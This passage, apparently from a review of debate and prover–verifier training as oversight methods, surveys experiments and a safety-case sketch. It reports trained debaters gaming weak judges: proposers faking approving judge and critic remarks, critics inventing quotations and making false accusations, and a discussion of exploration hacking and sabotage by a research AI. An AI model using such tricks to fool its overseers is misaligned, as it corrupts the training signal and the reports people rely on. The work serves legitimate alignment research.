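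Debate also helps less when the judge can read the source text. Elasky and colleagues conclude that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence, and that the judges had not become better at verifying arguments. A test of debate in which the debaters and the judge differ in ability therefore has to show them all the same material.

In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate without hidden text on problems in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images, using models weaker than the debaters as judges. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than in the hidden-text experiments. Carro and colleagues report that debate without hidden information offered little benefit over having the judge answer directly, and that it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

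This suggests that debate might work best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. Debaters who are only as strong as the judge have little to add, and a judge who is far weaker can't use what they add. Carro and colleagues tentatively think their results fit this pattern. In their debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each judge chose between two statements about a topic before the debate and again after it.

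| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, are statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debater in ability to benefit and that the small open models are too weak to evaluate its arguments. People do not fit this explanation easily, because they gained the most even though the gap between them and the debater is presumably the largest.

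A simpler explanation for some of these figures is that judges who already know the answer have little to gain. The facts were probably in the models' training data, and most of the models started near 90% accuracy. In another version, Carro and colleagues used prompts to give the models a general belief about each topic, true in half the cases and false in the rest. This lowered the models' starting accuracy to about 50%, and debate then raised GPT-4o's by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10. Without the prompted beliefs, the same debates had helped neither model. The models were no weaker than before, so the capability gap can't explain the difference.

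The human result is also modest. After a debate, people chose the right statement 57.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. Confidence was some guide to accuracy. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, those at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the cases.

Carro and colleagues also tried combining several judges. When people voted, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Voting did not significantly help the language models, and seven judges did no better than three. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote preserves them. Discussion among seven judges from different models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

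### Five pairings with nothing hidden

Elasky and colleagues studied what separates successful debates from unsuccessful ones. They used 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few examples of transformed grids and applies it to a new grid. A program can check the answers to both kinds of problem. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer.

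The critic first agrees or disagrees with the proposer's solution. The two then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and the judge rules. The baseline is open consultancy, which leaves out the critic. The measure is again macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts.

Elasky and colleagues also read samples of the transcripts and recorded, for correct verdicts, whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The last column of the table gives the share of these verdicts in which the judge had done so, first under consultancy and then in debate.

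| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Macro-F1 gain from debate | Judge checks: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grids | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
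| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two results are indistinguishable from zero. The gain for the larger Qwen pair depends partly on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, it fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better under consultancy while its performance in debate barely changed. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure, but they did not repeat the grid experiments with the simpler prompt.

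The gap between debater and judge in unaided solving does not predict these results. The Gemini debater solves five times as many puzzles as its judge, and debate helped. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair have almost identical gaps, 8.5 and 8.7 points, yet only the Qwen judge gained. Gemini 3 Flash benefited as a judge even though it solves only one puzzle in eight.

A judge this poor at solving problems can still benefit when the critic gives it something to check. On the grid puzzles, the critic may propose a different rule or point to a place where the proposed grid breaks the rule. The judge can then test the rule on the examples in the problem, which is far easier than discovering it. On programming problems, the critic can offer an input for which the code gives the wrong output. In both cases, the gap in reasoning then resembles the gap in knowledge on QuALITY, because the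 critic supplies a small piece of evidence that the judge can assess.

The critic mainly helps the judge reject bad answers. In the three successful pairings, the judge approved 7.3 to 10 points fewer of the incorrect solutions with debate than with consultancy, and rejected about as many correct ones. The F1 score rose by more than 20 points for incorrect answers in each pairing, and by 4 to 7 points for correct ones. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception, because it tended to reject too many good answers when it saw an answer by itself, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them. If the verdicts served as rewards, approving a wrong answer would be more harmful than rejecting a correct one, because it would reward the model for flawed reasoning.

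Hearing more from the proposer did not help the judge as much as hearing from a critic. When Elasky and colleagues used two independent consultants instead of one on the programming problems, the larger Qwen pair's macro-F1 was still well below its score with debate. In the successful pairings, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. A judge who saw only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

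This last result limits what we can learn from the experiment about the theory of debate. In the theoretical protocols, a long exchange gradually narrows a claim that is too large for the judge to examine. These judges could examine the whole answer from the start, and one good objection was enough, so the experiment does not test the obfuscated arguments problem.

### A better critic and a judge who checks

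Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better at classifying answers as correct or incorrect than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to verify.

The first condition compares the two parties on the judge's task, which is classifying answers. It rules out the gpt-oss pair and the smaller Qwen pair, where the debater is better than the judge at solving problems but not at classifying answers. In the successful pairings, the critic does classify answers better than the judge, and the judge's macro-F1 after hearing the critic comes within 3 points of the critic's own.

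The second condition concerns whether the judge keeps checking after a critic joins. The judges in the successful pairings did, but the gpt-oss judge checked much less. It worked through the problem in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, 31% under debate, and 16% when it saw only the critic's opening. The smaller Qwen judge's rate also fell. These two judges tended to summarise what each party had said and treat the critic's disagreement as testimony.

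How useful a model is as a judge or critic depends on its partner. In the experiment, Qwen3.5-35B gained from debate as a judge checking a larger critic's claims. When it was the critic and Qwen3-4B was the judge, it had almost no advantage in classifying, and the debate did not help the judge.

Both conditions hold in all three successful pairings and neither holds in the two unsuccessful ones, so we can't tell whether one alone would be enough. A pairing with a much better critic and a judge that only summarises would help separate them. The judges in the two grid pairings also have much lower solving rates than those in the programming pairings, so it is hard to separate the effect of the critic's lead from that of the task. Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation as a hypothesis that fits five cases.

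If this holds more widely, developers could test a pairing before relying on it. They would have the critic and the judge classify the same answers separately, then test whether the judge keeps checking answers itself after hearing from the critic. But the first test needs problems with known answers, and debate is most useful when nobody knows the answers. Developers would have to assume that a critic's lead over the judge on programming problems carries over to tasks such as designing a scientific experiment.

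Checking does not fully protect a judge from a mistaken critic. In these model pairs, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. This is probably partly because critics make mistakes on harder problems. But the drop also suggests that the judge often follows the critic, which helps only if the critic is usually right.

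### How far the positive results can be trusted

Macro-F1 can exaggerate an improvement. One reader of the study objected that consultancy makes judges more inclined to approve answers, and that macro-F1 penalises this bias more than accuracy does. Opus 4.6 solves 60.5% of the puzzles, so a judge who approved all of its answers would have an accuracy of 60.5% and a macro-F1 of about 0.38. A judge who tossed a coin would have a lower accuracy, 50%, but a higher macro-F1, about 0.49.

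The researchers replied with two other measures. Ordinary accuracy rose by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair, 10.8 for the Gemini pair and 10.9 for the Opus pair. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones, rose by 14.3, 14.0 and 13.1 points respectively. A judge who tosses a coin and one who approves everything both score 50% on balanced accuracy, so merely becoming more or less inclined to approve answers can't produce the gains in that measure. Neither measure changed significantly for the two unsuccessful pairings.

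The measured benefit of debate also depends on the baseline. In later tests on competition mathematics, debate raised the gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 from 0.682 under consultancy to 0.746. But the same judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, without any speeches, so debate had only undone the damage caused by a one-sided defence. In the three successful pairings on code and grids, debate also beat the answer-only baseline, by at least 15 points.

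Another objection is that debate is supposed to work even when a debater tries to mislead the judge, and this experiment has no such debater. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and the judge could see the critic's reasons for its position. Elasky and colleagues describe this critic as closer to a verifier than an advocate. If both models are trying to be accurate, the stronger one is usually worth following, and using the critic's verdict directly would be simpler. The hidden-text debates come closer to testing debate with a misleading debater, since one of the two models always has to defend a false answer. But that model is only prompted to argue as well as it can, and has had no practice at deceiving the judge.

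The five pairings also match models from the same developer, and mostly from the same family. Related models may process each other's arguments unusually well, which would make debate look more effective than it is. They may also miss the same errors, in which case an unrelated critic would catch more. The published pairings don't separate these effects.

Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier work that found larger models to be better critics but their own answers harder to criticise. These effects oppose each other as debaters improve, and five fixed pairings cannot show which will be larger. Engels and colleagues varied the gap systematically using Elo ratings and found that oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

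### Leaving the judge to decide what matters

Most of these debates are free-form, meaning the debaters write what they like in ordinary prose and the judge weighs the whole transcript. Michael and colleagues recommend this format, with quoted evidence among the arguments. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study its limits in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. The theoretical protocols leave the judge one small question to answer, but in a free-form debate the judge must decide which of many points the answer depends on. A weak judge may get that wrong even if it can assess each point correctly.

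A small experiment posted on an online forum suggests that checking a few facts may not help such a judge, and may even do harm. A language model wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, read a description and debated for three rounds, each making one statement per round. One defended the correct answer and the other the wrong one. The judge could not see the description, but it could ask a third copy whether the text supported an assertion, and that copy answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The judge was either another copy of the same model or a related one with 8 billion parameters.

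The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, over 318 debates for each combination of judge and number of questions.

| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

With the larger judge, the dishonest debater won 6 debates when the judge could ask no questions and 30 when it could ask two. In 39 of the same debates, the judge could ask up to 20 questions, and the dishonest debater won none. The smaller judge also did worst with two questions, though some of the changes in its results could be due to chance.

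The transcripts show two kinds of mistake behind the lost debates. In one kind, the judge asked about a true statement by the honest debater and received a wrong answer. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed, yet the answer was no. The honest debater then lost credibility for a claim that was essentially right. Mistakes of this kind accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new errors.

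About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors had another cause. The judge fact-checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and, when the check confirmed it, concluded that the dishonest argument was better. A verified quotation can mislead a judge in the same way if it is irrelevant to the question.

The first problem comes partly from an unreliable source of answers, which a better design could correct. The second depends on the judge's ability to recognise what would settle the dispute, and extra facts don't give it that ability. The experiment did not test the judge on the two answers without a debate, so some of the honest debater's success may have come from correct answers looking more convincing. It also can't show that the gap between judge and debaters caused the smaller judge's errors, because both judges faced the same debaters and the 8-billion-parameter model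 may be too weak to judge even a debate between models of its own size.

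## What happens when debaters are trained against a weaker judge?

Training pushes debaters toward whatever the judge rewards. Suppose a judge accepts any solution that names a famous theorem, even if the solution is wrong. Before training, this error affects only the few solutions that name one. But training rewards those solutions more than others, so the proposer writes more of them, until the error affects most of the judge's verdicts. A judge's accuracy before the debaters are trained is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy afterwards.

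The capability gap between debaters and judge also grows during training, because the debaters learn while the judge usually stays frozen. The judge's weaknesses may also be easier to learn than the task. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared training on a judge's verdicts with training on the true answers. The model trained on true answers earned much more reward on problems it had practised than on new ones, but the difference was much smaller for the model trained on a judge's verdicts. The team's explanation is that tricks that fool the judge work on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

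### Early experiments with a hidden text

In 2023, Anthropic reported an attempt to train debaters by reinforcement learning. Two copies of a Claude 2 model argued for opposite answers to a QuALITY question about a passage that the judge could not read. Neither saw the other's argument, because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. Each debater's reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the other answer.

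Training made the debaters more convincing, but stronger debaters did not make the judge clearly more accurate. The judge did improve when Anthropic also trained it to predict the true answers from the arguments. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% in 50 training steps, while another judge trained on the same questions without the arguments stayed at about 67%.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports a different result. The experiment used the same kind of question, but the judge stayed fixed while the debaters trained. The debaters were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They were trained on pairs of speeches for the same side to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. Their win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions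 rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, but they did not make the judge more accurate.

After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story. The versions that did best with the training judge also did best with an unrelated judge, GPT-4o (the correlation was 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, so they had probably learned some habits specific to the training judge. Refutation added little to the judge's accuracy, which was 77% after a debate and 75% when the two sides wrote their speeches without seeing each other's arguments. With a single consultant, accuracy was 68%.

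The gap between judge and debaters in this experiment was also unusual. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, was presumably far more capable than the 8-billion-parameter debaters, and was weaker only because it could not read the story. In both experiments, one debater always had to defend a wrong answer, so the results show how well a judge chooses between two given answers, but they can't show whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

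### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, with a judge that could see everything except the debaters' private reasoning. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. They used half the problems for training and half for validation, which means testing the model on problems it has not practised.

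The team compared four arrangements, naming the first three after the order in which the players write.

- **A:** The proposer writes a solution and the judge rules on it. This is the baseline, and the proposer's reward r is its share of the judge's eight verdicts.
- **AB:** A critic responds to the solution before the judge rules, and earns 1 − r.
- **ABA:** The proposer also answers the critique, and the rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution.
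- **True answers:** A program replaces the judge and compares the proposer's final answer with the known one. This gives a rough ceiling for the other three.

In AB and ABA, each training example focuses on one turn. The model writes the earlier turns once, then writes several alternatives for the chosen turn and continues the debate from each one to the end. Training reinforces the alternatives that earn more reward than the others.

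| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, proposer alone (A) | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique (AB) | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the distance between the baseline and the ceiling. Small errors could change that percentage substantially, because it divides a difference of two points by one of fewer than five, and the ceiling comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

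The larger difference appeared after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, accuracy then fell as training went on, while under debate it stayed near its highest level. This matters because developers would use a judge on questions whose true answers they don't know, so they couldn't tell when to stop training.

Debate took longer to reach its peak. Only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, and the team had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

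### How the judge's errors changed

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It uses the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts (true positives, TP) or rejects (false negatives, FN), and of incorrect solutions that it rejects (true negatives, TN) or accepts (false positives, FP).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

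To illustrate how the measure behaves with invented numbers, suppose the proposer always writes 70 correct solutions out of 100. The table gives the judge's verdicts before training and after each player has learned to exploit the judge.

| | Accepts, of 70 correct | Accepts, of 30 incorrect | Judge's accuracy | MCC | Proposer's average reward | Extra reward for a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
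| Before training | 63 | 9 | 84% | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Proposer exploits the judge | 69 | 24 | 75% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Critic exploits the judge | 28 | 1 | 57% | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The MCC falls whether the judge has become too lenient or too harsh. The proposer's reward rises if the judge is too lenient and falls if it is too harsh, so reward alone would be misleading.

In DeepMind's baseline, the MCC fell steadily while the reward rose, but under debate the MCC stayed stable for much longer. By 30% of the way through baseline training, about 90% of the proposer's solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic, and by 60% almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so the change in the proposer's writing was enough to make it check less.

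In one problem from a baseline run, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds nine letters, in order, during the day. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many orders are possible for the letters still to be typed. The proposer's solution relied on letter 9 always arriving next and being typed first. Each of the other seven letters is then either typed or still waiting, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the waiting letters have been typed, so the right answer is 704. The solution also included approving comments from an imaginary critic and judge. The real judge accepted 128 and failed to catch that its own restatement of the argument put letter 9 last instead of first.

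Debate-trained proposers did not develop these habits, although they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Some critiques exposed real errors, as debate is intended to do. In one example, the proposer gave the minimum of an expression as about 15.86, when it is about 15.97. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the proposer had relied on a value that no positive numbers could produce, and the judge rejected the answer. In other debates, the critic quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. These objections sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority.

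### A weaker judge and an extra rebuttal

To widen the ability gap between debaters and judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its visible reply to fewer than fifty words. With so little space to reason, the judge could hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely more on the debate.

ABA kept the judge's MCC most stable, followed by AB and then A, and the proposer's solutions ranked in the same order for accuracy. Training with ABA and the weakened judge produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with AB and the standard judge. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate. The team infers that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, although a low MCC slows learning. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, ABA showed no advantage over AB.

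The rebuttal did not make the critic more honest. Against the weakened judge, the real errors the critic found were almost always copying mistakes. It also invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold and capital letters. These tactics easily swayed the judge under AB. Under ABA, the critic behaved much the same way, and the proposer responded with its own capitals and accusations. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, which helped the proposer's accuracy.

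Preventing a judge from reasoning is also only one way to weaken it. The judge is still the same model with the same knowledge, and it might understand an argument if it had time to work through it. A judge that could not follow the argument at all might gain nothing from a rebuttal.

### When the critic overpowers the proposer

When debaters are much stronger than the judge, one can gain an advantage over the other if its role makes the judge's errors easier to exploit. In preliminary DeepMind runs, the judge was biased towards long answers, and the critic soon won on almost every problem as its replies grew much longer. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will probably lead debaters to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

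A critic that almost always wins also stops the proposer from learning. If the judge rejects 99% of incorrect solutions and 97% of correct ones, a correct solution receives an average reward only 0.02 higher than an incorrect one. With eight verdicts per solution, random variation would usually hide that difference.

To restore the balance, the team limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to the excess. The proposer's solution was exempt. All three limits worked and led to similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

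This remedy restricts what the critic can say, even when the critic is right. A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain to a weak judge, so the limit removes some of the help that debate is supposed to provide. The right limit presumably depends on the models, since a more persuasive critic might dominate the same judge in 50 words.

The debaters share their weights, but the critic's task is easier. The proposer must solve the problem and write a solution that survives criticism, while the critic only has to raise enough doubt and, in AB, has the last word. Training for one role can also interfere with learning the other, because both change the same weights. Separate models would avoid this interference but need twice the memory.

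Prompt instructions did not keep the critic honest either. In most runs, its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, because conceding brought it less reward. A prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour.

To test whether the critic lacked ability, the team trained it separately on solutions from a frozen proposer, using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. It could therefore often tell whether a solution was correct but had trouble convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge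 may change its verdict too rarely. Either problem would limit debate even when the critic classifies answers better than the judge, which is one of the two conditions Elasky and colleagues identified.

Anthropic tested the effect of an imbalance between debaters more directly in a 2023 experiment. It paired debaters with different Elo ratings and compared the judge's accuracy when the stronger one defended the true answer with its accuracy when the stronger one defended the false answer. The difference in rating seriously affected accuracy. Training the judge reduced this effect but did not remove it.

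A frozen critic cannot learn to exploit the judge, but DeepMind's preliminary runs with frozen critics, and others that permitted draws, did no better than the baseline and sometimes did worse. The team concludes that the critic must train alongside the proposer. This is plausible, since a proposer can learn to get past an opponent that never adapts, but the team published no figures for these runs.

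### Better answers from a misled judge

A concurrent experiment, posted on an online forum in 2026, found that the proposer's accuracy could rise while the critic hacked the judge. It used the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained with no critic, with a single critique, and with a critique followed by the proposer's rebuttal and the critic's reply. They also trained on the true answers. Each training step used 512 debates, and the published results come from a single random seed.

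With the weak judge, both forms of debate produced more accurate proposals than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on the true answers. In the longer form, however, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language. In many debates it first agreed that the proposal looked correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the Qwen model itself as judge, the same behaviour appeared more slowly, and the methods no longer differed clearly in how accurate their proposals were.

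The last row of the invented example above shows both happening at once. The judge rejects 42 of 70 correct solutions, and its accuracy is only 57%. But a correct solution still earns 0.37 more than an incorrect one, so the proposer has a reason to find the right answer. This judge is less accurate than the one the proposer exploits, but it gives the proposer a clearer signal. Training can work even when the judge rejects too many correct solutions, as long as it rejects incorrect ones at a higher rate.

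Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference from their results mainly to the task. They say the Qwen model had already largely mastered both solving the MATH problems and judging solutions, so the other researchers had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The problems DeepMind used left room to improve at both. DeepMind's models were also more capable, and its training updated all of their weights.

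This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's own critic also dominated the game until the team added word limits. In the forum experiment, a critique could run to 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words, several times DeepMind's longest limit. The order of turns may also matter. The Qwen critic spoke last in both forms of debate, which the researchers blame for part of the problem. DeepMind's critic also spoke last in AB, but in at most 150 words. An experiment that varied the word limits and the last speaker while using the same models could separate these causes.

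### Does the critic need to be trained?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 without training any weights. It used best-of-n selection to imitate training, in which a model writes many versions and the one the judge scores highest is kept. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the results. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500 per question.

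If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom among N solutions, and n draws are made with replacement, the chance that it comes out best is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and one draw, each solution has a 2% chance of being selected. The top solution's chance rises to 18% with ten draws and 33% with twenty. Raising n, the number of draws, shifts probability towards solutions the judge prefers, much as training does. Critiques are selected the same way, but the selection favours those that leave the proposer with the lowest score. Because the two selections are separate, the group could strengthen one player without changing the other.

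The experiment covered 28 questions across programming problems, grid puzzles, and mathematical proofs in Lean. On the programming problems, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly made them less accurate when there was no critic. Adding a critic, without selecting among its critiques, reversed this. Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. A rebuttal helped on programming problems and puzzles but reduced accuracy on Lean proofs, and optimising it also added little. Giving the proposer more thinking tokens did worse than debate on programming problems and puzzles but better on proofs.

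These averages combine questions with different results. Selecting stronger critiques helped on half of the ten programming problems, because the stronger ones were more likely to contain an input on which the program failed. One program used a formula for the expected length of a random walk on a tree. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on a centre with two branches of length one and calculated 6, which matched the formula. In a strong critique, the critic calculated 4 for the same case, and the judge became certain that the program was wrong. The true value is 5, so the case was a real counterexample, but the judge missed the critic's arithmetic error.

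The result is in tension with DeepMind's conclusion that the critic must train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment calls its evidence on critic optimisation inconclusive. Estimates become noisier as selection becomes stronger, and on several questions an ordinary critic already brought the proposer close to its maximum accuracy. A follow-up found that averaging the judge's scores over extra critiques helped, but choosing the harshest critique added little except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

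Both results could be true if an ordinary critic is adequate at first but fails once the proposer has learned to get past it. Best-of-n only selects from what a model already writes and treats every question separately, so it can't reproduce the failure in DeepMind's baseline, where the proposer discovered a trick on one problem and then used it on all of them. Arcadia Alignment lists this among the limits of its method and plans to compare the method with full training runs.

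### The assumptions of a debate safety case

Developers can set out their reasons for believing a system safe, with the evidence for each, in a document called a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument has four steps:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
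2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate from drifting upwards.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

DeepMind's runs offer some evidence on the first step. The team matched each player against opponents saved slightly earlier and later in training. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of the run and the proposer after about 40%, with no sign that they were cycling through the same strategies. Stable play may still fall short of the best play, since these matches can't reveal a strategy that neither player ever tried.

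A model might also deliberately avoid such strategies, even though they would earn reward, so that training does not reinforce them. The sketch calls this exploration hacking. Developers would need evidence that it has not happened, and the sketch leaves open how to get that evidence. DeepMind tested a much milder problem by instructing the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. But the proposer was following a prompt rather than protecting an aim of its own, and Kenton and colleagues leave tests of learned misalignment to future work.

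The sketch also assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. The training experiments cast the most doubt on this assumption, because they show that debaters can seek out a judge's errors and make them more frequent. Carro and colleagues call preventing such exploitation an open challenge and cite theoretical work in which a judge's systematic errors allow dishonest debaters to win. The sketch concerns prover–estimator debate, where people would rule only on small final claims. The judges in these experiments ruled on whole solutions, so their failures do not directly refute the assumption. The experiments also do not test the sketch's other main assumption, that debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments.

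On the second step, even DeepMind's best debate-trained proposers got about a quarter of the new problems wrong. Proposers trained on true answers still got 23% wrong, so most of these errors probably come from limited skill rather than a misled judge. A developer would still have to count them in any bound on mistakes.

The third step requires debate to keep working as long as the system is in use. Each round of training gives the debaters another chance to find the judge's errors, so even a slow decline in the MCC could eventually matter. Debate held the MCC stable for much of a single run, which is encouraging. But the team could measure the MCC only because it had the true answers, which a company using debate to supervise new research would not have.

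## How much weaker than the prover should the verifier be?

Unlike a frozen debate judge, the verifier in prover–verifier training can learn from its errors between rounds, so its size matters differently. A verifier that is too small may never learn to recognise a wrong solution, while one large enough to solve the problems itself puts little pressure on the prover to explain its solutions. Theory gives little guidance on the best size between these limits, and the best evidence comes from a single set of experiments at OpenAI.

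### Why the verifier must commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game in a simpler form than the one OpenAI later used. A single prover always argues for "yes", and a verifier tries to answer correctly. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the true answer is "yes" and works against it otherwise. The verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one.

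Whether the players reach this outcome depends on who chooses a strategy first and whether they have already seen the problem. Anil and colleagues analysed eight possible orders, which reduce to four cases.

| Order of play | Result |
|---|---|
| The verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy | It can always give the one answer that is right for this problem, and learns nothing about checking |
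| The prover commits first, before anyone sees the problem | The prover does best by giving the verifier no information |
| Both choose at once, before anyone sees the problem | A complete and sound verifier is stable, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover |
| The verifier commits first, before it sees the problem | The outcome is stable exactly when the verifier is complete and sound |

A small example shows why a prover that commits first has a reason to be uninformative. A bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the verifier has to name it after seeing only the prover's message. The prover can either send the bit or always send the meaningless message 2. Its goal is to get the answer 1 whatever the bit is, and its loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to the answer 1.

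If the prover commits to sending the bit, the verifier learns to read it. Whenever the bit is 0, p is zero, so the prover's average penalty is infinite. If the prover commits to sending 2, the verifier can only guess, so p is always 1/2 and the penalty is 1 (with base-2 logarithms). The prover therefore prefers to send 2, which reveals nothing about the bit.

A verifier that commits first can adopt the rule "answer 1 only if the message is 1". The prover can no longer gain by withholding information, so it might as well send 1 whenever it can. In this example, it can send 1 only when the bit is 1, much as a valid proof exists only for a true claim.

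Real training only approximates this order. The prover that Kirchner and colleagues train responds to a fixed verifier, but that verifier learns from past provers' solutions, whereas in the theory it anticipates how the next prover will respond. Anil and colleagues also alternated between training the two players, because computing the prover's future response takes a lot of computation. They found that updating the verifier several times for each prover update helped, especially early in training, when the verifier might otherwise learn to ignore the prover.

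In one experiment by Anil and colleagues, each image was a 10 × 10 grid containing one plus sign, either red or blue, and the prover argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could examine only parts of the image, so it relied on the prover to say where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and optimised messages directly to fool it, and in the best of four runs it resisted almost all of them. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected no false claims. However, the verifier's handicap was a lack of information, like that of the judges who could not read the story in the QuALITY debates, so we can learn little from the experiment about how much skill a verifier needs.

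### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

The theorem that Kirchner and colleagues proved covers the game with two provers, helpful (h) and sneaky (s). With v again for the verifier's score and c for the correctness of the final answer, the verifier's reward is

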